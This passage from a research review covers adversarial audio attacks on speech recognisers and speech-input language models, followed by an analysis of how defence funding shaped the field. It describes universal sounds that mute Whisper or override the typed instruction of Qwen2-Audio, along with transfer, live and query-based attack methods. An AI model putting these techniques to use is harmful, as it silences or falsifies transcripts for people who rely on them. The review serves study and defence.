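| Transcribe | 0.64 s, peak 0.2 | 62.4% | 79.4% |
| Transcribe | 5.12 s, peak 2.0 | 98.2% | 57.6% |
| Translate | None | 100% | 55.3% |

(The last column is high even without an attack because two good translations often use different words.)

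The strongest sound overrode the setting almost every time, and the translations were nearly as good as those Whisper makes when set to translate. But it was eight times as long as the faint sound and could have a hundred times the amplitude. Its peak limit of 2.0 is, on the usual scale, twice what an ordinary audio file can hold, so the limit hardly constrained it. The 42.9% for the faint sound is more informative about an attack that someone might fail to notice.

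Almost every recording came out entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger sound only increased the share that switched. One would expect this from a decoder that builds on its own output, because once the first few words are in English, the next word is likely to be English too.

The attack also worked on German, Russian and Korean, with at least 95% of the output in English, but the translations were worse, partly because Whisper inserted extra words. In Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. Whisper apparently treated the attack sound as this phrase, which may be part of how the attack worked, since an English opening makes the decoder more likely to continue in English.

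Cambridge University Press & Assessment, part of the researchers' university, paid for this work and for the group's later study of speech language models.

### Speech-input language models

Many newer systems replace Whisper's decoder with a general-purpose language model, which receives a typed instruction, such as "Transcribe the speech", along with the output of an audio encoder. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, tested attacks on two of these systems. Qwen2-Audio combines the encoder from a large Whisper model with a 7-billion-parameter language model, while IBM's Granite-Speech uses a different encoder and an 8-billion-parameter language model.

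Both could be muted, but only with longer sounds. The table shows the share of LibriSpeech recordings with an empty transcript, separately for greedy search and for beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts.

| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
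| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer sounds to the size of the models, which are about nine times larger than the medium Whisper. That may be right, but the models also differ in design and training. Beam search partly protected Granite-Speech because its default settings favour longer transcripts over empty ones. The benefit to a user is small, because WER was still 58.4% with the 3.2-second sound and the transcripts that survived sometimes contained repeated or invented phrases.

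The written instruction was as easy to override as Whisper's task token. When the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, about 81% of its output was in French. When they added a 3.2-second sound before the speech, 96% of the output was in English. This output was an accurate transcript, with a WER of 6.3% compared with 5.2% for an ordinary request to transcribe. The same sound also worked when the instruction asked for Chinese, a target language that had not been used in training the sound.

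The sound could also override only part of an instruction. When the model was told to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French, it still got the gender right 91.5% of the time under attack, almost the same as before, but 95.3% of its output was in English. This sound was trained on the model's own transcripts. A version trained on human transcripts often made the model transcribe the speech instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 55.6%.

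Ma and colleagues then made sounds meant to mute only some speakers. One muted 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. Another, aimed at men, muted 71.2% of their recordings and raised women's WER only from 4.5% to 6.6%. A third muted 85.4% of English recordings and no French ones. Each sound is the same for every recording, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the speech that follows. Qwen2-Audio can identify a speaker's gender with about 93% accuracy, and the attack seems to exploit the same information. Someone who tested the system using only unaffected voices would find little wrong.

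Making any of these sounds required access to the model's weights. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) includes newer targets, among them VibeVoice-ASR and the commercial service GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, but builds its attack using other models. Success against the newer targets would depend on the attack transferring to them, so it would not show how well they withstand an attacker who has their weights.

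### Which weaknesses come from the decoder

A high error rate under attack does not by itself show that a decoder is weak. In Olivier and Raj's earlier smoothing study, an untargeted attack at 35 dB raised the WER of DeepSpeech 2 from 8% to 63%, which is in the same range as the results for Whisper. DeepSpeech 2 is a CTC recogniser, which labels audio frame by frame, so that method offers no general protection.

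Early stopping is more specific to models like Whisper, which output a token to end the transcript. Any speech after that point is lost, so a sound that ends before the speech begins can delete a whole sentence. Carlini and Wagner had made DeepSpeech, another CTC recogniser, output nothing, but they had to spread noise through the recording so that every speech frame was labelled blank. Language models that take speech as input have the same weakness as Whisper, because they also use a token to end their answers.

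The attacks on language and task exploit Whisper's use of tokens to set both. A plain CTC recogniser has no task token to override and no language token that affects every later word. Fixing these tokens in the software does not fully prevent the attacks, since Raina and Gales overrode a task token that was fixed throughout. A setting is binding only if it limits what the decoder can write, for example by excluding tokens from other languages. That would be difficult for languages that share an alphabet and for speakers who mix languages.

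It is harder to tell how much ordinary word errors affect later words. The wrong-language transcripts and the repeated English phrase show that an early mistake can affect what follows. In the untargeted attacks, however, the perturbation covers the whole recording, so later words may be wrong because of earlier mistakes or because the sound is still misleading the model. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the decoder the correct opening words during an attack and counting the errors that remain, but none of these studies did so.

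The control tokens suggest some simple checks. When Whisper was muted, its speech check still detected speech, so a service could flag an empty transcript whenever speech was detected. It could also flag English output from a system set to transcribe French. Raina and colleagues left detection to later work, so it's unclear how well such checks would work against an attacker who knew about them. They would also be less useful against partial suppression, where the transcript contains real words in the right language but ends too soon.

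## Whether an attack on one recogniser works on another

Nearly all the attacks on Whisper needed the model's weights, which someone attacking a closed transcription service doesn't have. That attacker can instead develop the attack on another model, called the surrogate (a transfer attack), or develop it using the service's transcripts (a black-box attack).

Adversarial examples transfer well between image classifiers. For speech, the early evidence was mixed. Yuan and colleagues reported that adversarial songs built using Kaldi also worked on iFLYTEK. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that such songs failed on a slightly modified version of Kaldi, though Yuan and colleagues had not claimed that they would work there. According to the survey *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), most attack papers had not tested transfer, and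 those that had tested it largely failed to achieve it. In the survey's own tests, attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence did not transfer even between copies of DeepSpeech 2 trained in the same way. Another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), argued instead that gradient-based attacks could transfer.

### Why a chosen sentence rarely carries over

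In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why transfer is limited in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They began by changing parts of DeepSpeech, but its transfer rate stayed at 0% throughout, so they could not compare the effects of the changes. They then built a toy recogniser with about 250,000 parameters that recognised only the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies with the same settings, perturbed recordings until one copy transcribed them as a chosen wrong digit, and counted how often the other copies gave that digit too. After that, they changed one part at a time and retrained.

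| Change to the toy recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| No MFCC step | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of one per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |

(A recurrent network reads the frames in order and carries a memory from each to the next.)

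The drop from 42% to 4% is roughly what would happen if each digit transferred independently. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, all four transfer about 3% of the time. With the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. But this can't fully explain the failures on DeepSpeech 2, where even individual words of the target did not transfer.

Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognisers to stay safe from this kind of attack, because the features that block transfer also make recognisers accurate. Any general recogniser does need two of those features, long sentences and large vocabularies. But by then some of the most accurate models had dropped both the MFCC step and the recurrent network.

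### The exception: self-supervised models

Later in 2022, *Watch What You Pretrain For*, by Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, showed that targeted attacks do transfer between models such as Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM, although Abdullah had led the study that predicted they wouldn't. These models are trained in two stages. In the first, called self-supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden parts of a speech recording from the rest, without transcripts. In the second, it trains on transcribed speech, usually with a CTC output.

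Their attack minimises the loss on two surrogates at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon} \; L(f_1(x+\delta),\, y_t) + L(f_2(x+\delta),\, y_t) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

It differs from Carlini and Wagner's method in three ways that make the perturbation less specific to the surrogates. The size limit $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so the search doesn't end with a perturbation that barely works. The surrogates keep dropout on, which disables random parts of the network at each step. The attacker runs 10,000 steps but keeps the perturbation that works best on a third model, Data2Vec. With dropout, the attack took longer to succeed on the surrogate, but in the example the researchers plotted, a perturbation made without dropout did much worse on other models.

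They perturbed 85 short LibriSpeech recordings at an average of 30 dB and played the perturbed files to 12 other recognisers. The match in the table is 100% minus the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence.

| Recogniser | Output | Self-supervised pretraining | Match with attacker's sentence | WER against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | CTC | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
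| Data2Vec Large | CTC | Audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| Four others | CTC | Audiobooks | 50.4% to 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | CTC | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | CTC | Common Voice only | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC Large | CTC | None | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | Sequence-to-sequence | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain, two models | Sequence-to-sequence | None | 5.9% and 6.5% | 86.4% and 90.6% |

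(The study caps WER at 100%.)

The 80.9% is a word-level score, not the share of sentences that came out exactly as the attacker wanted. It is also a favourable case, because HuBERT XLarge is a larger version of one of the surrogates and was trained on the same audiobooks. The match fell to about 20% for the two models pretrained partly or entirely on other speech. That is still far more than anyone had achieved on DeepSpeech 2.

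To check that pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained two versions of wav2vec 2.0 without it. Both were less accurate, which could have distorted the comparison, so the team also tested a pretrained model that had been trained on only ten hours of transcribed speech. Its WER was 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of the smaller model without pretraining. Under attacks made using larger pretrained models, the ten-hour model's output matched the target text on about 43% of characters, compared with at most 11% for the model without pretraining. Unrelated English sentences match on 15% to 20% by the same measure, so the attacks had no targeted effect on the model without pretraining.

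Their explanation is that pretraining makes models more alike. A recogniser trained only on transcripts has to learn just enough cues to tell words apart. Speech contains more cues than that, so two recognisers may rely on different ones. A model pretrained to predict the sound itself must learn most of the cues. A perturbation for a full sentence depends on many cues, so it fails if the second model doesn't use some of them.

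The researchers tested part of the argument but did not measure this overlap. They trained five small recognisers without pretraining and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. This attack transferred 18% of the time.

Olivier and Raj (2022) had noticed the problem a few months earlier, in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. In one test, they attacked only the public pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model, before it was trained to transcribe, by pushing its internal representation of a recording away from the original. At 20 dB, this gave a WER of 96% on one recogniser that had started from that model and 82% on another. A larger wav2vec 2.0 model, pretrained separately, had a WER of only 10%. If a company adapts a public pretrained model and keeps its own version secret, an attacker can therefore still use the public model as a good surrogate.

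### Spoiling a transcript is easier

An untargeted attack can succeed by producing any wrong words, so it can transfer between models that have less in common. Olivier and Raj compared targeted and untargeted attacks across several designs, all trained on LibriSpeech. They made the untargeted perturbations with PGD at 25 dB and the targeted ones with Carlini and Wagner's method. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network, and a transformer compares all parts of the recording with one another.

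| Surrogate | Recogniser under attack | Untargeted: WER against the truth | Targeted: WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, sequence-to-sequence, same encoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, sequence-to-sequence | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, sequence-to-sequence | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours, same pretraining | 80.0% | 48.2% |
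| wav2vec 2.0 Large | wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 37.5% | 62.7% |

The first three recognisers attacked had WERs between 4% and 5% on unaltered audio. All three made several times more errors when given perturbations made for a different recogniser, but none came close to transcribing the attacker's sentence. In the Hopkins tests between DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso, perturbations also transferred better at causing errors than at producing a chosen sentence. A perturbation that transfers only well enough to cause errors still harms captions.

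### Attacking speech as someone speaks

The attacks described so far start from a finished recording. A live attack has to begin before the attacker knows what the speaker will say. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, proposed using live attacks to protect privacy, by playing a quiet sound in a room to stop nearby devices from transcribing a conversation.

Their system records the last two seconds of speech, and a neural network uses them to produce half a second of perturbation to play half a second later. Each prediction takes 14 milliseconds. The researchers train the network to produce sounds that disrupt recognition across the many things a person might say next. The perturbation's peak is at most 0.008 times the speech's peak, or about 42 dB below it, and the researchers compare the sound to quiet air conditioning.

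| Recogniser | WER, no attack | WER, attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 80.2% |
| DeepSpeech with a language model | 9.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSpeech with a denoiser | 12.1% | 47.0% |
| DeepSpeech after adversarial training | 18.7% | 52.5% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, not used to train the attack | 3.8% | 28.0% |

White noise at the same level raised DeepSpeech's WER only to 12.8%. The 28.0% WER on wav2vec 2.0 shows that the attack transfers, but only 6.4% of characters were wrong, so a reader could probably work out many of the misspelt words. Human transcribers made 4% more errors with the attack than without it. Chiquier and colleagues also played the sound in real rooms, but they give examples from those trials rather than an error rate.

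Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, give the attacker a guess at the next words. Their attack works in four steps:

1. Listen to the first one to four seconds and transcribe them with the recogniser under attack.
2. Give the transcript to Llama 3 8B, a language model, which predicts up to 15 more tokens.
3. Feed the sound heard so far and both pieces of text to a small network, which generates three seconds of perturbation.
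4. Add the perturbation to the next three seconds of speech at 20 dB.

The network learns by attacking a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser, so training needs that model's weights. Once trained, it needs no further optimisation. For comparison, the team trained the same network without text. The ranges below cover the four listening times, and "delay" is the time between listening and attacking.

| Delay | Wav2vec 2.0, with text | Wav2vec 2.0, sound only | HuBERT, with text | Whisper small, with text |
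|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% to 35.6% | 12.6% to 19.9% | 9.1% to 19.1% | 4.1% to 4.9% |
| 0.5 s | 16.3% to 21.2% | 14.2% to 19.6% | 7.8% to 11.5% | 4.2% to 4.5% |
| 1.0 s | 11.3% to 19.0% | 11.1% to 17.7% | 5.0% to 10.8% | 4.2% to 4.4% |

The clean WER is about 2% for the first two models and 4% for Whisper.

The headline figure of 35.6% assumes no delay, which this system cannot achieve. The team measured 0.56 to 0.73 seconds for the whole calculation on a data-centre processor, nearly all of it spent on the language model, so the one-second row is the realistic one. The sound-only version skips the language model and needs only a few milliseconds, so it could work with the half-second delay that Chiquier and colleagues allowed for recording and playback. Its WER averages 17.1% at that delay, while the version with text averages 17.0% at one second. On this evidence, an attacker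 loses about as much by waiting for the language model's guess as they gain from using it, though a faster model would change that.

It's also unclear why the text helps. When the researchers replaced the guess with what the recogniser would have written for the next three seconds, the attack became weaker in every test without a delay. If the benefit came from knowing the next words, the correct words should have worked at least as well. Each setting appears to rest on a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

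Xie and colleagues say their attack does about three times the damage of the best earlier live attack. Their comparison uses their own version of Neural Voice Camouflage, which reached at most 12.2% on wav2vec 2.0 even though they trained it on that model. The original reached 28.0% on a wav2vec 2.0 model that was not used in its training. The older method may therefore be stronger than the comparison suggests, although the tests differ. The original kept attacking to the end of the recording, while the new version covers only three seconds.

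Their attack also beat 40 steps of PGD that had access to the entire recording, which suggests the PGD was weak. They altered only digital files and ran no listening test. At 20 dB, people could probably hear the perturbation.

### Does Whisper's decoder protect it?

None of the four attacks tested on Whisper transferred to it. These were the attack trained on wav2vec 2.0, the same attack trained on HuBERT, the version with the correct next words, and a universal perturbation. With each of them, Whisper small's WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean WER. The universal perturbation had raised HuBERT's WER to 8.5% on average, so even a crude attack transferred between the two CTC models.

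Xie and colleagues conclude that the cause is Whisper's architecture. They suggest that its decoder uses the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch of audio, and that its spectrogram input and word-piece tokens lack the features that a perturbation built for CTC models exploits. They also suggest that its encoder can use the clean audio on both sides of the damage, but this explanation is weak because the transformer in wav2vec 2.0 also processes the whole recording.

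The decoder is a plausible reason, but the test can't isolate its effect. Whisper also differs from the two CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, in its input, its tokens and its much larger set of transcribed training data. The CTC models are much more alike. Both take the raw waveform and output letters, and both were trained on the same kind of audiobooks. The team tested only one small Whisper model and built every attack on a CTC model.

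Earlier results also count against the idea that decoders protect recognisers in general. The attacks that Olivier, Abdullah and Raj built on two CTC models gave sequence-to-sequence recognisers WERs of 63% to 91% at 30 dB. These attacks were ten decibels fainter than the one that failed on Whisper, although they covered the whole recording and took thousands of steps per file. M-CTC, which has no decoder and no self-supervised pretraining, was about as hard to steer towards a chosen sentence as the models with decoders. When a CTC recogniser and a sequence-to-sequence recogniser shared an encoder, the untargeted attack gave the sequence-to-sequence recogniser a WER of 121%, and its decoder could not recover the sentence from the encoder's corrupted output.

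A decoder seems to make a white-box targeted attack harder. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, trained recognisers with one encoder and two outputs, a CTC layer and a decoder. Such a system can combine the scores of both outputs or use either alone. They ran PGD with full access to the model and measured WER against the attacker's sentence, so a higher WER means the recogniser resisted the attack better.

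| Training | Output used | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | CTC | 37.5% | 7.1% |
| Decoder only | Decoder | 93.4% | 49.8% |
| Both, equal weight | Both | 61.6% | 20.4% |
| Both, equal weight | Decoder | 99.9% | 63.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they come from the same trained network. Switching off the CTC output tripled the target WER after 2,000 steps. Das and Chau think an attack can easily make the CTC output extremely confident, so its score outweighs the decoder's when the system combines them. Training the encoder to identify accents as well raised the target WER to 67.0%.

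But the decoder only slowed the attack. The target WER was still falling at 2,000 steps, and an attacker could have continued. The target sentences were also "lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler text. A decoder trained on English would give such text a very low probability, so the test probably exaggerates its advantage over CTC. Olivier and Raj found a much smaller difference with English targets. Their attack succeeded every time on transformer models with and without a decoder, and the perturbation had to be only 3 dB louder with the decoder. For their LSTM models the gap was 9 dB, and the attack on the decoder succeeded only 66% of the time.

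None of this tests transfer to Whisper. A fairly cheap experiment could, by exchanging the outputs of the two models and keeping their encoders fixed:

| Encoder | CTC output | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0 | WER rises from 2% to as much as 35.6% | Not tested |
| Whisper small | Not tested | WER stays near 4% |

Researchers could test the missing combinations by training a CTC output on Whisper's frozen encoder and a decoder on wav2vec 2.0's, using the same transcripts and tokens, and then running the existing attack files through both systems. If Whisper's encoder still resisted the attacks with a CTC output, the decoder could not be the main reason for its resistance. If it failed, and wav2vec 2.0 resisted better with a decoder, the evidence that the decoder provides the resistance would be much stronger.

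A second test should build attacks on a different sequence-to-sequence model, to find out whether Whisper resists transferred perturbations in general or only those from CTC models. Xie and colleagues suggest a related step, adding a sequence-to-sequence model to the surrogates during training. Until someone tries this, the result is not a good reason to consider Whisper secure, especially since white-box attacks work on it.

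### Querying a commercial service

An attacker who can query the service may not need a surrogate. One option is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly discards the least damaging perturbations in a collection, then combines and alters the rest. Olivier and Raj ran one for 2,000 rounds at 20 dB, and the seven recognisers they tested reached WERs of only 11% to 25%. Their attack used the model's loss to rank the perturbations, which is more information than an attacker gets from a service that returns only text.

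Signal-processing attacks need far less information. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an attack that removes the weakest components of the sound, which people hardly miss but some recognisers depend on. The attacker queries the recogniser to find out how much to remove. Audio made for a recogniser that is hard to fool tends to work on easier ones too. Audio that defeated Google's model for phone calls also defeated each of the other models tested at least 42% of the time.

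An attacker cannot use these attacks to choose the words the recogniser outputs, and later results were weaker. Olivier and Raj found that a version of the method had little effect on LibriSpeech unless the change was louder than 20 dB, which people could easily hear. They suspect the method works best on recordings that are already hard to transcribe.

Abdullah and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attacks relying on repeated queries had not succeeded against real-world recognisers. Their list of such attacks includes *Devil's Whisper* (2020), whose title describes attacks on commercial devices, so the claim is at least disputed. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues presented ALIF as a low-cost attack on black-box speech platforms. Xie and colleagues group it with methods that need the complete recording, which would rule it out for live speech.

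Other researchers want to avoid queries, since a service can charge for them, limit them or notice thousands of nearly identical uploads. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) still calls transfer between speech recognisers an unresolved problem, and suggests that perturbations fit the surrogate model used to create them too closely.

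## What defence funding changed, and what it did not

GARD's speech teams published their main papers in 2021 and 2022, before most of the attacks on Whisper. Defence money might have started research on adversarial audio, or moved it towards defences and shared tools. DARPA's choice of tasks and scores might also have left research on full transcription underfunded. We can roughly check these possibilities because researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements.

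### Who paid for which papers

The table covers thirteen papers. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018), an early military-funded one from the University of California, Los Angeles, attacked a small network that recognises single words. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds civilian research in the United States, and IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

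| Paper | Type | System | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues, 2015 | Attack | Google Now | NSF, in part |
| Alzantot and colleagues, 2018 | Attack | Single-word recogniser | National Institutes of Health; NSF; US Army Research Laboratory and UK Ministry of Defence |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | Attack | DeepSpeech | NSF; Qualcomm; Hewlett Foundation |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2021 | Defence | Speaker identification | DARPA (GARD) |
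| Żelasko and colleagues, 2021 | Defence | DeepSpeech 2; Espresso | DARPA (GARD) |
| Olivier and Raj, 2021 | Defence | DeepSpeech 2; Espresso-based recogniser | US Army Research Laboratory; DARPA |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2022 | Defence | Hybrid recogniser | DARPA (GARD and Reverse Engineering of Deceptions) |
| Mehlman and colleagues, 2022 | Defence | DeepSpeech 2 | None |
| Raina and Gales, 2024 | Attack | Whisper | Cambridge University Press & Assessment |
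| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Attack | Qwen2-Audio; Granite-Speech | Cambridge University Press & Assessment |
| Wong and Shen, 2025 | Attack, with simple defences | Small Whisper models | None in the main text |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2026 | Defence | Whisper; wav2vec 2.0 | NSF; IARPA |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | Attack | wav2vec 2.0 | A "funding body", not named in the main text |

The thirteen papers are a small, non-random sample. Three come from one GARD team at Johns Hopkins, which makes DARPA look more important than it would in a full count. The table also lists no Chinese or continental European funder, although a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the CommanderSong attack and researchers in Guangzhou and Wuhan wrote *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. It therefore provides little evidence of how governments outside the United States and Britain have shaped the field.

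Acknowledgements rarely give amounts or say which part of the work the money paid for. Vaidya and colleagues list five NSF grants but say their work was "partially funded" by them. Olivier and Raj name DARPA but no specific programme.

### The attacks came before GARD

On this evidence, defence money did not start the field. The NSF funded Vaidya and colleagues' 2015 attack on Google Now, and civilian, corporate and charitable funders supported Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, which later researchers used as a standard test. Both appeared before DARPA asked for proposals in February 2019.

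Bruce Draper, who managed GARD for most of its life, gave a similar account of the wider subject in his interview with the Open Source Initiative, describing the programme as a response to existing research. He said that academics published the first papers on attacking AI systems in about 2015, that by 2017 somebody had used such an attack against a malware-detection company, and that DARPA then decided it had to find defences.

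The military did have some part in the early attacks, however. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence helped to pay for the work of Alzantot and colleagues, which appeared in January 2018. The target network chooses between words such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go", and the attack needs only the probability it gives to each one:

1. Make a collection of copies of a recording and add random noise to some of the samples in each copy. The noise changes only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in a sample, which is less than 1% of the sample's largest possible value.
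2. Score each copy by the probability that the network gives to the attacker's word.
3. Pick pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and combine each pair into a new one.
4. Add a little more random noise and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The team took 500 recordings of ten words and tried to turn each recording into each of the other nine words, which made 4,500 attacks. The attack succeeded 87% of the time and took a median of 37 seconds per recording on a desktop graphics card. Twenty-three listeners then labelled 1,500 of the successful recordings. They gave the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

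Alzantot and colleagues used this trial-and-error method because they thought there was no efficient way to compute gradients through the MFCC step. Carlini and Wagner computed those gradients efficiently in a paper from the same month, and they attacked whole sentences. The research would probably have developed in much the same way without the military's contribution, although the single-word attack became a convenient test for early defences.

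### From attacks to defences

All four DARPA-funded papers in the table are about defences, compared with only two of the other nine. Much of this difference follows from the contract, since GARD's rules did not let the teams develop new attacks. The pattern shows that DARPA got the kind of work it asked for, but not that DARPA caused the field as a whole to turn towards defence.

The turn had started earlier. Carlini and Wagner knew of no defence for audio in January 2018. By the end of that year, at least two papers had described methods for detecting attacks on single-word recognisers: *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) and *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*. Each study used the method of Alzantot and colleagues to generate 1,800 attacks,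 20 for each pair of different words. In the noise-flooding study, 128 of these failed to fool the recogniser, leaving 1,672 to test the detector.

These detectors could warn of an attack, but they could not recover what the speaker had said. GARD refused to fund methods that only detected attacks, and its speech teams tried to restore the correct transcript. This is stronger evidence of DARPA's influence than the number of defence papers. Detection was the easier problem, as WaveGuard's results later suggested, so researchers might have kept working on it for longer without GARD's restriction.

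GARD also made it easier to share tools. DARPA required every team to provide source code and representative input data, and wanted a testbed that other organisations could use, with a library of published attacks and GARD's own defences. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that the programme's website added tutorials from Google and datasets from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He also said a Linux Foundation group for AI projects had given the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox "graduated" status because so many people were working on and using it.

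The best evidence that this helped speech research is the study by Mehlman and colleagues, who ran their tests in Armory and name no funder. But that is one paper, and even with the shared software its results were not easy to compare with others. Mehlman and colleagues measured a far lower error rate for the Parallel WaveGAN defence than the Hopkins team had, but the two teams used different training and attack settings. A common testbed can make results comparable only if researchers also agree on the settings.

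### Whether transcription lost out

GARD gave transcription a low priority, since DARPA asked only for "limited-dictionary speech to text", and only in the later phases. But three of the four DARPA-funded papers in the table defend recognisers that transcribe full sentences with an open vocabulary. The manuscript by Żelasko and colleagues is dated 4 March 2021. If GARD started on 1 December 2019, as DARPA told applicants to assume, its second phase was only three months old by then. On that schedule, the Hopkins team went well beyond the minimum almost as soon as speech to text entered the programme.

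DARPA's call set no size for individual awards and did not divide the money between images, audio and video. Without those figures, nobody can say how much transcription received or whether it was underfunded.

The papers show signs that computing power and code were scarce. Żelasko and colleagues never ran an adaptive attack on their best defence because Espresso was too large, and Olivier and Raj had one graphics card. Olivier and Raj also tested their sequence-to-sequence recogniser only with untargeted attacks, because they knew of no available code for a targeted attack on such a model. Qin and colleagues had already attacked a recogniser of this kind in 2019, and the Hopkins team had adapted that method to Espresso earlier in 2021. A common testbed should provide shared code for such attacks, so GARD seems to have left a gap here.

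But a shortage of computing power is common in academic research. Wong and Shen, who mention no connection with GARD, say limited resources kept them from using more than a small part of their dataset and from finishing the training of one of their attacks. The DARPA-funded teams may have had more computing power than most of their colleagues but still too little for the tests that mattered.

DARPA's scores had little visible effect on published transcription research. They suited tasks with one correct label, and Żelasko and colleagues reported three kinds of word error rate instead. The scores may have mattered more in GARD's own evaluations. The Hopkins papers describe only one GARD audio test, which involved identifying 40 speakers. For transcription, the team chose its own 100 recordings from LibriSpeech.

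OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, and none of the DARPA-funded papers in the table tests it. The later papers on Whisper and similar systems had other funders, including a publisher of English exams, so research on this kind of recogniser did not depend on GARD.

### What nobody can know without a comparison

The speech groups at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon already existed when DARPA started GARD. Without GARD, they might have built the same defences with money from the NSF, or they might have worked on something else. A list of funded papers doesn't show which would have happened.

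In speaker recognition, Jati, Hsu and colleagues at the University of Southern California published their comparison of defences five months before the Hopkins team published its own. Two groups were working on nearly the same problem at nearly the same time, which suggests that some of this research would have happened without defence funding. This is weaker evidence about transcription, where adversarial training and strong attacks need much more computation.

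The most useful comparison would be between applicants DARPA funded and those it almost funded. The two groups probably had similar skills and interests in 2019, so a difference in their later papers would be fairly good evidence of the funding's effect. The comparison would require DARPA's rankings of the proposals and enough speech teams in both groups, but a programme with about 15 partners may never have had that many.

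Even that comparison would miss the work on noise that researchers may have given up. GARD excluded general robustness to noise, so researchers who joined the programme had less time for it. If researchers switched from noisy rooms to adversarial perturbations because of defence funding, some of the gain in research on adversarial robustness was a loss to research on noise. Acknowledgements can't reveal that loss, because there is no record of the papers researchers gave up.

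### Defence scientists in Australia and Singapore

Defence organisations outside the United States have also taken part in this research, and two of their scientists have co-authored attack papers. *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attack that uses a language model to guess a speaker's next words, has four authors. Three are at the University of Melbourne, and the fourth, Paul Montague, is at the Defence Science and Technology Group, which does research for Australia's Department of Defence.

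Xie and colleagues report that their funding agreement, unusually, requires the funder's approval before they release any code, even anonymously. They can ask for approval only once a journal or conference has accepted the paper, and they say they will publish the code when they get permission. The main text does not name the funder, and Montague's affiliation is not enough to identify it.

Because of this condition, reviewers could not look at anonymous code, as they often do when they judge a paper. Xie and colleagues compared their attack with their own version of Neural Voice Camouflage. That version did much less damage than the original had done on a similar model, and only the code would show whether they had rebuilt it correctly. They do give the training procedure and settings, and they used public models and recordings, so another team could try to reproduce the attack from scratch.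 But a skilled attacker could do the same, so the condition delays honest checking at least as much as it delays misuse.

Xie and colleagues defend publishing attacks in general. They accept that their work could do harm, particularly to people who rely on spoken communication and cannot easily check a transcript. But they argue that speech recognisers could still have weaknesses if no attacks were published, and that the people who use them would then have a false sense of security. This is a good argument for describing an attack, and also an argument for releasing the code, since a defender needs a working attack to test against.

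Bingquan Shen, the co-author in Singapore, works at DSO National Laboratories, the country's defence research organisation. He and Zheng Jie Wong of the National University of Singapore studied how to cut Whisper's transcripts short, then tried simple defences. They mention no limit on what they could publish. They also report limited resources, which suggests that a defence laboratory's involvement does not imply generous funding.

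The affiliations on the two papers show that defence scientists took part, but they are not evidence of a military plan. Both papers deal with public models and public recordings. Under GARD, DARPA paid for defences and would not let its teams invent attacks, whereas scientists at these two defence organisations co-wrote papers presenting new ones.

### After GARD

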